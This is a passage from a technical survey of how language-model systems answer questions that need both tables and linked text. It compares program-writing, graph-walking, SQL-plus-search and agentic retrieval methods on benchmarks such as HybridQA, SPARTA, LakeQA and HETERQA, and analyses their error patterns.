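2. Trace the path from the question to the answer in the context. If a step has no supporting fact, the fact is missing. Searching for the answer's text is not enough, because "46" may appear in a table with nothing to identify Robson.
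3. Ask about each step separately, with the same context. For example, ask who became Middlesbrough's player-manager in 1994, and then how many goals Bryan Robson scored for West Bromwich Albion. A wrong reply means that the model overlooked or misread that fact. If it succeeds when given only the relevant row or passage, the length or the distractors are probably to blame. If it still fails, the tester should check the format.
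4. If the model gets every separate step right but the whole question wrong, the join has failed. Asking it to write out its reasoning may show where.

Testers should count refusals separately. If the model declines to answer even though it has all the evidence it needs, the tester can repeat the question and tell it to commit to an answer. A correct reply then suggests that the model first refused out of caution rather than because its reasoning failed.

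Each check should be run several times, since one correct reply may be luck. Invented names also help, because they stop a model from passing the third check from memory.

The same runs show how much of the decline comes from errors compounding across steps. Suppose that, when asked each step separately, a model gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 92% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should answer about 0.95 × 0.92 = 87% of the full questions correctly. If it answers only 70% correctly, the other 17 points come from failures to join the facts. To avoid assuming independence, the tester can take only the questions where the model gets both steps right separately and count how many it still gets wrong when asked in full.

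## Answering with database queries and programs

InfoQA splits a question into steps, but a model reads the whole context at every step. Other systems send each part of the question to the source that can answer it, using a database query for the table and a model to read the relevant text, then join the results. The model doesn't have to count table rows by reading them, but it does have to split the question correctly and carry each result into the next step unchanged.

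*From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026) gives a model a fixed list of operations, such as filtering rows, joining two tables, averaging and sorting. The model writes a plan in which each step performs one operation, usually on the result of an earlier step. These operations aren't enough when a condition appears only in prose. For example, *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of records that combine fields with free text, includes questions that select records by year and then ask whether a certain event occurred. A query can select the records by year, but determining whether the event occurred requires reading the free text.

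### A program that can ask for a passage

The question "What is the nationality of the driver who took position 4 at the 2004 United States Grand Prix?" can illustrate three designs. The table has 20 rows, with columns for position, driver, constructor, time and gap. The row for position 4 names Jenson Button, and a linked biography describes him as British.

HProPro, the system that Shi, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploring Hybrid Question Answering via Program-based Prompting*, has a model write a Python program from the question and the table. For this question, the program could be:

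```
def solve(table):
    for index, row in table.iterrows():
        if check(row['Pos'], '4', '=='):
            return extract_info(row['Driver'], 'nationality')
```

Ordinary Python goes through the rows. The two special functions call a language model:

- `check` compares two values by meaning, so it can match "Beijing" with "the capital of China".
- `extract_info` finds the passages linked to a cell and asks a model for one fact from them.

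The program finds Button's row, gets his nationality and returns "British". If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and writes a new version.

The Middlesbrough question is harder for this design because the first fact it needs, who became a manager, is in the text and not the table. A program would have to call `extract_info` for every player until it found Robson. HProPro is designed to avoid this by searching the passages before writing code. If the search finds Robson's biography, a model replaces the description in the question with his name, which leaves a simple table look-up. On 200 HybridQA questions, removing this step lowered F1 from 54.6 to 50.0.

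### A walk from cells to passages

ODYSSEY, by Agarwal, S and Devaguptapu (2025), in *Hybrid Graphs for Table-and-Text based Question Answering using LLMs*, builds a graph instead of writing a program. It answers the Grand Prix question, which comes from their paper, in four steps:

1. A model picks out the key terms in the question and matches them to columns. "Position 4" goes with the position column and "driver" with the driver column.
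2. The software links the cells in each row of those columns. It also links cells to the names, dates and other items found in their passages.
3. It starts from the cell that best matches "position 4" and follows up to three links. One link leads to Jenson Button, and a second leads to "British".
4. A model reads the cells one link away, with their passages. If it can't answer, it gets the material two links away, then three, and finally the whole table and all the text.

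Button's biography is attached to his table cell, so the model can answer after following the first link. About 10% of HybridQA questions needed the whole table and text.

Unlike HProPro, ODYSSEY uses the table mainly to decide what the model should read. It has no separate tool for counting or averaging, so the model has to do that itself.

### SQL combined with passage search

TableRAG, by Yu, Jian and Chen (2025), keeps two copies of every table. One is in an SQL database. The other is written out as text, cut into chunks and stored with the passages, and each table chunk has a link to a description of its full table. The system then repeats four steps, up to five times:

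1. A model looks at the most relevant table and writes the next part of the question, such as "Which driver was in position 4?"
2. A search finds 30 chunks of text, and a second model keeps the best three.
3. If any of the three came from a table, a model writes an SQL query and the database runs it. Here the result is Jenson Button.
4. A model compares the query result with the chunks. If they disagree, it has to explain the conflict and choose an answer.

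In the next round, the system asks for Button's nationality and finds it in his biography. For the Middlesbrough question, the system would use the biography in the first round and the SQL query in the second.

A weakness of the third step is that if the search ranks three passages above every table chunk, the system never runs a query, even when the question needs one.

All three designs can return "British", the expected answer, but that answer is probably wrong. The table's columns look like those of a qualifying session, in which Button was fourth. He retired from the race itself, and Jarno Trulli, an Italian, finished fourth. A correctly written query therefore gives a wrong answer if it runs on the qualifying table, and a model that answered "Italian" using facts learned in training would be marked wrong.

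### TableRAG's results

Yu, Jian and Chen also built a benchmark, HeteQA, with 304 questions about 136 Wikipedia tables. A model wrote each question together with a working query, and two software engineers checked the answers. Some questions were then revised to depend on text as well. In one, the system must find the comedy with the most cast members among Australian films released in the second half of 2012, then name the people who wrote it and starred in it. SQL can find the film, *Kath & Kimderella*, by counting the commas in each cast list, but the writers' names are in an article.

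Only 18% of the questions need both sources. The others test how well a system handles one source, usually a table.

These are the percentages of correct answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. WTQ is the benchmark of questions about single tables. In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and searching, here without SQL.

| Method | HybridQA | WTQ | HeteQA, one source | HeteQA, both sources |
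|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text search | 20.3 | 82.6 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| ReAct | 43.4 | 69.8 | 26.4 | 44.4 |
| TableRAG | 47.9 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 40.7 |

TableRAG's clearest gain is on HeteQA questions that need one source. The paper attributes this to SQL, which can calculate over a whole table, while the text search gives the model only a few chunks. But the gain doesn't show that SQL is better than giving a model the whole table. HeteQA also favours SQL because every question began as something a query could answer.

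ReAct did slightly better than TableRAG on questions that need both tables and text, answering 24 of 54 correctly compared with TableRAG's 22. With DeepSeek-V3, TableRAG was ahead, 51.9% to 47.4%. The benchmark is too small to show which method is better at joining tables with text.

The TableRAG paper claims an improvement of at least 10% over the strongest alternative. This is true of the overall HeteQA scores, but on WTQ, TableRAG was only two points ahead of a single text search.

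### Tables with thousands of rows

HybridQA's tables have about 16 rows on average, so they are a weak test of whether programs help with large tables. SPARTA, whose questions come from SQL queries, is a better one. Park and colleagues ran HProPro and ODYSSEY with GPT-5 in the oracle setting, where the systems received the right tables and passages. These are the F1 scores:

| Questions | Average table size | HProPro | ODYSSEY |
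|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 16 rows | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| SPARTA, all domains | | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| SPARTA, basketball | 3,280 rows | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| SPARTA, films | 10,054 rows | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| SPARTA, medicine | 200 rows | 41.0 | 54.2 |

Both systems scored at least 30 points lower on SPARTA than on HybridQA. Neither system had to search a large collection for evidence, so failed retrieval doesn't explain the drop. Table size may not explain all of it, because SPARTA's questions also require more calculations and longer chains of steps.

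HProPro did better on the two domains with large tables, and ODYSSEY did better on the small medical tables. This fits their designs, since a program can check 10,000 rows as easily as 20, while ODYSSEY has to reduce the table to something a model can read. However, the domains also differ in their questions and text, so a stronger test would ask the same questions about shorter and longer versions of one table.

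HProPro had a higher F1 than ODYSSEY on table-only questions (45.2 versus 39.2) but a lower one on questions that needed text (16.3 versus 28.6). These raw scores are safer to quote than the paper's description of them, which calls ODYSSEY's loss "even steeper" and gives it as 23.0%. Calculated from the scores, the relative loss is 27% for ODYSSEY and 64% for HProPro.

HProPro also depends more on the model it uses. With GPT-3.5, an old model, it scored 25.3 on HybridQA, compared with 42.2 for ODYSSEY. With GPT-5, it scored one point higher than ODYSSEY. Writing a correct program probably requires a stronger model than reading a short selection of text does, so comparisons made with old models may underestimate methods that write programs.

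### How these systems fail

**Splitting a question into steps can change its meaning.** One SPARTA question excludes players who meet all three of these conditions: they were centres above a certain height, were born after 1970, and were the ninth pick in the draft. GPT-5's program excluded the tall centres, then kept only players who met the other two conditions. The code ran without an error, so an automatic repair step would not have caught the mistake. On questions with a negation, HProPro's F1 was 28.7.

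A system can also split a question into too many steps. Yu, Jian and Chen attribute ReAct's low scores on table questions to breaking one calculation into separate steps, such as filtering and then averaging. Information can be lost between these steps, whereas one SQL query can perform them all. TableRAG's instructions therefore tell the model not to split a question that the table can answer by itself.

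**Queries can fail when names or values are written differently.** A search for "Bryan Robson" returns nothing if the database lists him as "B. Robson", unless the query allows for both. The empty result looks the same as a correct finding that no such player exists. ODYSSEY matches by similarity instead, but it still sometimes misses a match, as it did with "1,301 acres" and "1,301". Agarwal and colleagues examined 41 wrong answers and attributed eight to this kind of matching. The model had the right context in only three of the 41.

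**The program can't get the fact from the text.** Shi and colleagues sorted HProPro's errors on 200 HybridQA questions. Their percentages fit the 104 answers that exact match marked wrong:

| Error | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| `extract_info` found nothing usable | 37.5% | 39 |
| Wrong answer, often from the wrong column | 26.0% | 27 |
| Right answer in different words | 25.0% | 26 |
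| Program failed to run | 11.5% | 12 |

In one case, the question asked which shipbuilder designed a patrol boat. The program searched the boat's passage for an answer to "Who is the shipbuilder?" and found none, although the reference answer was Brooke Marine. The model had written that question without seeing the passage, so it couldn't adapt the wording. In another case, a program meant to find a pilot's air force base read the passage linked to the wrong table cell and returned the wrong base.

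About a quarter of the errors were acceptable answers that exact match marked as wrong, as were 17 of ODYSSEY's 41 errors. For example, one program returned "the Southeastern Conference (SEC)" when the reference was "Southeastern Conference". Exact match therefore understates both systems' accuracy.

**The system groups or ranks rows incorrectly.** These are the F1 scores on SPARTA questions that require each operation:

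| Operation | HProPro | ODYSSEY |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping rows | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| Sorting or taking the top few | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Counting, averaging or finding a maximum | 37.2 | 28.4 |

Python can group and sort, so HProPro's low scores come from the programs the model wrote rather than from a limit of the language. Park and colleagues describe all these scores as markedly below average, but ODYSSEY's grouping score is almost the same as its overall average of 35.6, even though ODYSSEY has no grouping or sorting operations. Questions that involve grouping may be easier in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much each operation lowers the score.

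### Newer agents that use SQL and web search

More recent systems let a model decide after each result whether to write another database query or search again. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) tests such agents on HybridDeepResearch, a set of 380 questions. To check that each question needed both SQL and web search, the team tested an agent with each tool alone and discarded any question it could answer.

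The team ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight times on each of 120 hard questions. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at least once, followed by the average percentage correct over the eight attempts:

| Order of work | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Database, then web | 40.0 / 19.7 | 47.5 / 27.5 |
| Web, then database | 45.0 / 19.1 | 32.5 / 12.8 |
| Each separately, then compare | 77.5 / 43.4 | 77.5 / 44.1 |
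| All questions | 54.2 / 27.4 | 52.5 / 28.1 |

Both models did much better when they could use the two sources separately and look for an answer that appeared in both. This agrees with SPARTA's finding that chained queries are harder than parallel ones. But parallel questions may also be easier to guess, because either source can narrow the possible answers to a short list, and the models had eight attempts.

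The agents' typical mistake varied by question type. Some got the right name from the database but then left it out of a broader web search. Others found the right name on the web but then used the wrong formula in SQL. On parallel questions, agents sometimes returned a candidate from one source without checking it against the other.

Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridResearcher*, tried to teach a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to carry results between the sources. Before this training, the model solved 30.8% of the same 120 questions at least once in eight attempts. Training it on SQL tasks alone gave 31.7%, on search tasks alone 15.8%, and on both kinds of task 29.2%. The score rose to 59.2% only when the training examples required the model to use a result from one source in the other. Further training by trial and error raised it to 60.8%.

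Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.8% in their tests, only slightly higher than the small model. But the small model averaged 27.2% over the eight attempts, compared with 37.3% for Claude, so it is much less reliable for someone who asks once. Claude's 65.8% is 13 points higher than in the earlier test on the same questions, but the two teams used different agent software and judge models, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

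Yoon and colleagues also found that a model can answer correctly without using both sources. When they collected examples from a larger model and kept those with the right answer, 79.5% contained no substantial SQL query. The larger model had often answered from memory, so they invented new facts for some training questions to make the model look them up.

Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes when carrying results between sources.

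### When a query is better than reading

A query works better when the answer depends on many rows and the values it needs are already in columns. SPARTA's largest salary table has 13,980 rows. At about 20 tokens per row, writing it out would take roughly 280,000 tokens, but a database query can return the highest salary directly. The result is exact if the query expresses the question correctly and the data is right.

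For small tables with linked text, reading everything can work as well as using queries or programs, or better. In a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues on samples of 200 HybridQA questions, GPT-4 had an F1 of 63.0 when it read the table and text directly and reasoned step by step, compared with 54.6 for HProPro and 66.0 for ODYSSEY. Direct reading and HProPro were almost equal on exact match, at 48.5% and 48.0%.

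Selecting the text first helped a weak model most. On 500 HybridQA questions, these were the F1 scores:

| Model | Whole table and text | ODYSSEY |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.1 | 46.4 |

ODYSSEY also reduced the average input from 7,195 tokens to 4,846, including the initial analysis of the question. But it took about 5 seconds per question, compared with 1.5 for direct reading. A current model might gain even less accuracy from this selection when the full context is only about 7,000 tokens.

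Many questions require both reading text and running queries. For the Middlesbrough question, a system would naturally read the biography to identify Robson, then run a query to get his goals. If the question instead asked for the average goals of all players who later became managers, the system would have to read each player's biography before calculating the average. SQL would make the calculation exact, but one misread biography could still make the result wrong.

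A test that compares a query system with direct reading should use the same model and questions for both, and include tables small enough to fit in the prompt. Saving each query and its result makes errors easier to trace. If the Middlesbrough answer is wrong, the saved steps show whether the system chose the wrong man, looked in the wrong column, or never ran a query.

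## Searching large mixed collections for the evidence

A system that has to find its own evidence usually does much worse than one that receives it. Park and colleagues gave HProPro, which answers by writing programs, the right SPARTA tables and passages. They then made it search the whole collection with HELIOS, the best search system on OTT-QA, an older table-and-text benchmark. Both runs used GPT-5. These are the F1 scores:

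| Domain | Evidence supplied | Evidence searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 33.1 | 19.0 |
| Films | 47.1 | 21.6 |
| Medicine | 41.0 | 27.3 |
| Average | 40.4 | 22.6 |

The score for films fell by more than half. The film tables are also the longest, so if the search returns only part of a table, a program that counts rows will get the wrong total.

The same combination of HELIOS and HProPro had an F1 of 56.0 on OTT-QA, which reuses HybridQA's questions and small tables. A reading model trained for OTT-QA scored 65.2 there but only 11.6 on SPARTA, so a system's good score on one collection is a poor guide to its score on another.

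### How search errors and reasoning errors mix

In a chain question, each search depends on what the system concluded from the last one. Suppose a system reads about Middlesbrough's managers and wrongly picks Steve McClaren instead of Robson. It then searches for McClaren's goals and never retrieves Robson's row. This appears in the log as missing evidence, although the system first went wrong when it misread the text about the managers.

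Conversely, if the search returns only McClaren's biography, the model may accept him as the answer, and the error looks like careless reasoning.

Search errors compound, as reasoning errors do. If a search finds each required document 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it finds all the documents for a 13-document question only about 25% of the time.

Park and colleagues compared a run with supplied evidence to a run with search, and Sánchez did the same with the full folder. This comparison measures how much performance drops overall when the system has to search for the evidence. To find which step in a chain fails, a tester can also supply the correct result of one step and check whether the system finds the document for the next.

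### Recall and rank

Researchers score the search separately by checking which results are correct and how high they appear. Two common measures are:

Recall@10 = correct results among the first ten / all correct results

Reciprocal rank = 1 / position of the first correct result

MRR@10 averages the reciprocal rank over all questions, counting zero when none of the first ten results is correct. Suppose a search for the Middlesbrough question puts Robson's biography first and his table row fourteenth. Recall@10 is 1/2, because only one of the two required units is in the first ten. The reciprocal rank is 1, a perfect score, even though the system can't answer the question from those ten results. Recall is therefore more useful for questions that need several facts.

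### Eight hops to a Brooklyn school

*LakeQA*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests search over a collection of about 40 million files (9.5 terabytes) from Wikipedia and Data.gov, the US government's open-data site. Some of the tables have millions of rows.

One question asks for an elementary school in or near Clinton Hill, a neighbourhood in Brooklyn, with small classes and few violent incidents. The answer takes eight hops by the team's count:

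1. Hop 1 uses Wikipedia to find the neighbourhoods that border Clinton Hill, such as Fort Greene and Williamsburg.
2. Hop 2 uses a table of school locations to list the elementary schools in the area.
3. Hops 3 to 5 use class-size records to keep the schools that averaged at most ten pupils per class between 2008 and 2011.
4. Hops 6 to 8 use incident records to find which remaining school had the fewest violent incidents.

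Annotators wrote these chains by hand. An annotator turned a fact from one document into a question, then looked for a second document that could support a question requiring the first answer. After repeating these steps, the annotator rewrote the chain as one question and removed words that would reveal the source. For example, the incident file has "vadir" in its name, so the question refers to violent incidents instead. At least four people reviewed each of the 1,007 questions.

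The team counts one hop per document, so eight hops overstates the depth of the chain. Hops 3 to 5 are probably three yearly files that an agent can read in any order, and so are hops 6 to 8. That leaves about four steps that depend on each other.

The number of documents is also uncertain. The paper gives an average of 13.12 per question, while LakeQA's *Details* page gives 7.67.

### What the agents found and opened

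The agents could search by name or keyword, list and download files, and run Python code on them. The search returned only the names of datasets, not their contents. These are percentages for all 1,007 questions, with models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Exact match | Required documents in search results | Required documents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.4 | 38.9 | 6.0 |
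| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.4 | 26.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.2 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

No model tested on the larger set of questions reached 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.9%, but the team ran it only on a smaller set of 135 questions because it cost $2.51 per question.

DeepSeek-R1 answered 16% of the questions correctly but opened fewer than 0.5% of the required documents. Most of its correct answers must have come from memory, guesses or documents not marked as required.

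Some questions are easy to answer by guessing. One of LakeQA's published examples uses six state spending and pay tables to identify a Missouri agency, then asks who founded the historically Black university in the city where the agency is headquartered. A state agency is probably based in the capital, Jefferson City, so a model can skip all six tables. The extra triples in the Guatemala question likewise support the answer, but a model may not need them.

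The LakeQA team concludes that most failures come from missing evidence. For three models, it sorted the 135 attempts on the smaller set by how far each one got:

| Outcome | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 24 | 45 |
| Search returned no required dataset | 112 | 31 | 20 |
| Search returned one, but the agent opened none | 10 | 56 | 19 |
| Agent downloaded one but didn't use it | 0 | 4 | 2 |
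| Agent used one but answered wrongly | 10 | 20 | 49 |

In about three-quarters of the failures, the agent never analysed a required file, which supports the conclusion, but many of these cases came from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2's most common failure was to ignore a required dataset that its search had returned. Only about 2% of the documents it retrieved were required, and it had to choose among them largely by name, which helps explain this failure.

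More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures came after it had used a required file. Some of these may still be search failures rather than reasoning errors, because the count includes any failure where the agent used at least one required file, even if it never found the others.

Accuracy also fell as questions needed more documents. All the models did best with eight or fewer, and their scores dropped sharply at 14 or more, especially above 18. Questions that need more documents let errors compound and use more of the agent's limited number of turns. An agent could download at most five files at a time, so downloading 20 documents took at least four turns.

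### The same questions with better tools

LakeQA's low scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In *SANA*, Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on the same 135 questions, and it answered 56.3% correctly, compared with 2.2% in the original test. Their search returned a description and preview of each source, and their software summarised long histories and prompted the agent to reconsider when it kept repeating itself.

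They used a language model to judge answers, which is more lenient than exact match. But when the LakeQA team tried a judge model and human graders, both still marked only three of GPT-5-mini's 135 answers correct. Better tools therefore probably explain most of the gain. With them, a small, cheap model beat Claude Opus 4.5's original score, so current systems can score above 35%.

Wijaya and colleagues then replaced parts of the system with nearly perfect versions. The ideal search returned only required sources. The ideal plan gave the agent the right sequence of smaller questions. The ideal analysis tool returned a checked result, or had a stronger model write the code. These are the percentages of correct answers:

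| Setup | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts ideal | 76.3 | 37.0 |
| Ordinary planning | 66.7 | 34.1 |
| Ordinary search | 63.0 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary analysis | 57.8 | 28.9 |
| All three parts ordinary | 56.3 | 20.7 |

GPT-5-mini loses 9.6 points when only planning is ordinary, 13.3 when only search is, and 18.5 when only analysis is. These losses add up to 41.4 points, but the model loses only 20 when all three parts are ordinary, because many of the same questions fail whichever part is ordinary.

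Attributing a fixed share of the lost points to search is therefore misleading. Ordinary search lowers performance by 13.3 points when everything else is ideal. Once analysis is ordinary, making both search and planning ordinary as well lowers it by only another 1.5 points.

GPT-5.4-nano, the weaker model, also had trouble deciding what to look for. Its score rose from 37.0% to 51.8% when it received the required sources directly in its context instead of having to request them from the ideal search. GPT-5-mini gained less than one percentage point from the same change.

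Search mattered less in a smaller collection. On a version of the data-analysis benchmark KramaBench adapted to include 1,764 sources, ideal search raised GPT-5-mini's score by 6.0 points, while ideal analysis raised it by 14.5.

An agent can identify the right person or place and still fail to find the right fact about it. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Astudillo and Florian, 2026) tests agents with questions that describe something without naming it and then require a calculation. An agent might have to recognise the Zugspitze, a German mountain, find its height and put the number into a formula. The best model identified the subject 86% of the time but answered only 20% of the questions correctly, mainly because it failed to retrieve the right properties. The score is low partly because the researchers removed questions that another model, gpt-oss-120b, could already solve.

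### Finding businesses on Yelp

*HETERQA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests searches for records rather than short answers. Its 857 questions ask for businesses on the review site Yelp. The evidence comes from reviews, photos, locations, a table of business details, and a graph of features that a language model extracted from the reviews.

Every question uses the table and one or two other sources. The team started from possible answers and worked towards the question:

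1. Pick two or three conditions from the table, such as a city and parking, and run a query to find the businesses that meet them.
2. Search the reviews, photos and graph for businesses that the query missed because a table value was blank. A photo might show a car park, for example. Discard any business whose table entry contradicts a condition.
3. Pick one candidate and take a further condition from another source, such as friendly staff or being within 2 km of a certain café.
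4. Check which of the other candidates also meet that condition.
5. Have a model write the question, then remove businesses whose reviews or photos contradict it.

A query counts a blank as a non-match, so without the second step a system could be penalized for finding a business that does have parking.

Each question has 2.3 correct businesses on average. Models judged whether a business qualified in most cases, and people checked the unresolved ones. Thirteen graduate students rated a sample of 200 questions for naturalness, variety and usefulness, but did not assess whether the answers were right.

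These are the results for the main kinds of search, each with a second model reordering the results:

| Method | Recall@10 | MRR@10 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 27.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| Similarity of meaning | 24.3 | 12.8 | 1.0 |
| Keywords and meaning combined | 32.8 | 23.5 | 5.6 |
| ReAct agent | 24.1 | 22.9 | 132.1 |
| Self-RAG agent | 25.8 | 25.3 | 108.5 |

The combined search found the most correct businesses. Self-RAG, an agent that decides after each step whether to search again, check its results or stop, ranked its first correct business slightly higher on average. It had a correct business in its first five results for only 31% of questions, so it usually either ranked one near the top or missed them all. Its MRR@10 of 25.3 therefore doesn't mean that the first correct business was typically fourth.

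Su and colleagues conclude that agents are better at placing correct results near the top. The MRR@10 scores support this, but the combined search had a correct business in its first five results for 32.9% of questions, slightly more than Self-RAG did.

Both agents ran on Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, so the comparison doesn't show how a leading model would perform. None of the methods could query the table as a database or search the graph directly. They searched the table as text, although the team had used a query to find the first candidates. A system that filtered the table by city before reading reviews might do much better.

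The benchmark has 511 questions with three sources and 346 with two, so it could show whether three-source questions are harder. But the published breakdown by source gives only the gains from changing the method, not the scores themselves. For questions that combine locations with the graph, adding keywords to the best meaning-based search raised Recall@10 by 3.3 points, compared with 8.5 overall. Su and colleagues take such small gains as a sign that these questions are hard, but the gains alone don't establish this because the scores could have been high or low to begin with.

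In a final test, models received the first 30 businesses and had to select the right ones. Gemma 4 31B had the best F1, at 16.0. Unlike recall, F1 penalises wrong selections, so this score is not directly comparable with the Recall@10 of 32.8. Returning the first ten businesses would give an F1 of roughly 12, because fewer than one of them is correct on average.

### Choosing among 309 sources

A system with many databases must also decide which to search. OmniRetrieval, by Baek and colleagues, chooses among 309 sources: 286 relational databases, 15 graphs with labelled links, seven document collections and Wikidata. It works in four steps:

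1. A model reads a catalogue that describes every source, including the tables and columns in each database, and picks up to three.
2. It writes a query for each in that source's own language, such as SQL for a relational database. For a document collection, it writes an imagined passage and searches for similar text.
3. Each source runs its query.
4. The model reads the results and keeps the relevant ones.

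A model that considers several sources can see some results before deciding which to use. Five models from 2026 averaged 44.3 out of 100 on retrieval this way, compared with 40.0 when they had to commit to one source at the start. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 52.7.

Giving the system the correct source every time raised its average score to 61.9. Choosing the wrong source therefore accounted for about 18 lost points, and failures within the right source accounted for another 38. Some answers counted as failures were good answers from a different source. When a more lenient model judged the answers, the system scored 65.9 when choosing its own source and 74.6 when given the correct one.

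The benchmark marks only one correct source for each question, so it tests choosing between sources more than joining them. The system writes all its queries from the original question. For the Middlesbrough question, it could pick both the biographies and the players table, but it would have to write the SQL query before retrieving Robson's name. It would need a second round of queries to use the name.

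### One search or repeated searches

Chain questions often need more than one search, because the words for the second search appear only in the results of the first. Robson's row doesn't mention Middlesbrough, so a search based on the original question could easily miss it. Searching again can also make up for a bad first attempt. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), an agent missed the needed document in its first round of searching but found it later for 18 of 120 questions.

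The accuracy gained from repeated searching varies widely. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search with an agent that could search any number of times, using the same underlying search model. It reports nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports recall@1, which is based only on the first result. Both papers used BRIGHT, a benchmark where the relevant document may share few words with the question. Another benchmark, ViDoRe v3, consists of business documents.

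| Source | Test and measure | One search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | ViDoRe v3, nDCG@10 | 64.4 | 69.2 |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | BRIGHT, nDCG@10 | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| *AgenticRAG* | BRIGHT, recall@1 | 8.4 | 49.6 |
| Su and colleagues | Yelp, Recall@10 | 32.8 | 25.8 |

The first two agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Yelp agent used the 9B model. The choice of model probably matters. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues replaced Opus with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gain fell from 8.7 points to 2.5. On ViDoRe v3, Opus searched 9.2 times per question and gpt-oss-120b 2.4 times. *TableSeek* (2026) reports a similar pattern in table search, where a 30B model kept improving over several rounds and a 4B model stopped improving almost at once.

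Repeated search is slow and uses many tokens. On ViDoRe v3, one search took 0.67 seconds, while the Opus agent took 136 seconds and read about 759,000 tokens per question, and scored less than five points higher. The agent in *AgenticRAG* used far fewer tokens, 52,300 per question on BRIGHT, which was still 2.6 times as many as a single search. On questions about long financial reports, it used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search and answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% it reached when given the right evidence.

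More searching can also lead an agent away from the answer. On one of the Taiwanese history questions, the agent followed a plausible but wrong document. The fixed system did well by writing several versions of the query at once and combining their results, which brought up the right document and another that supported it.

An agent can also save time by sending several queries together. In *AgenticRAG*, this reduced the average number of tool calls from 6.79 to 4.79 with about the same recall. The approach suits parallel questions, where the system knows from the start what to look for. In the Brooklyn question, an agent could request all three years of class sizes at once, but it would still have to find the neighbourhoods before it could list the schools.
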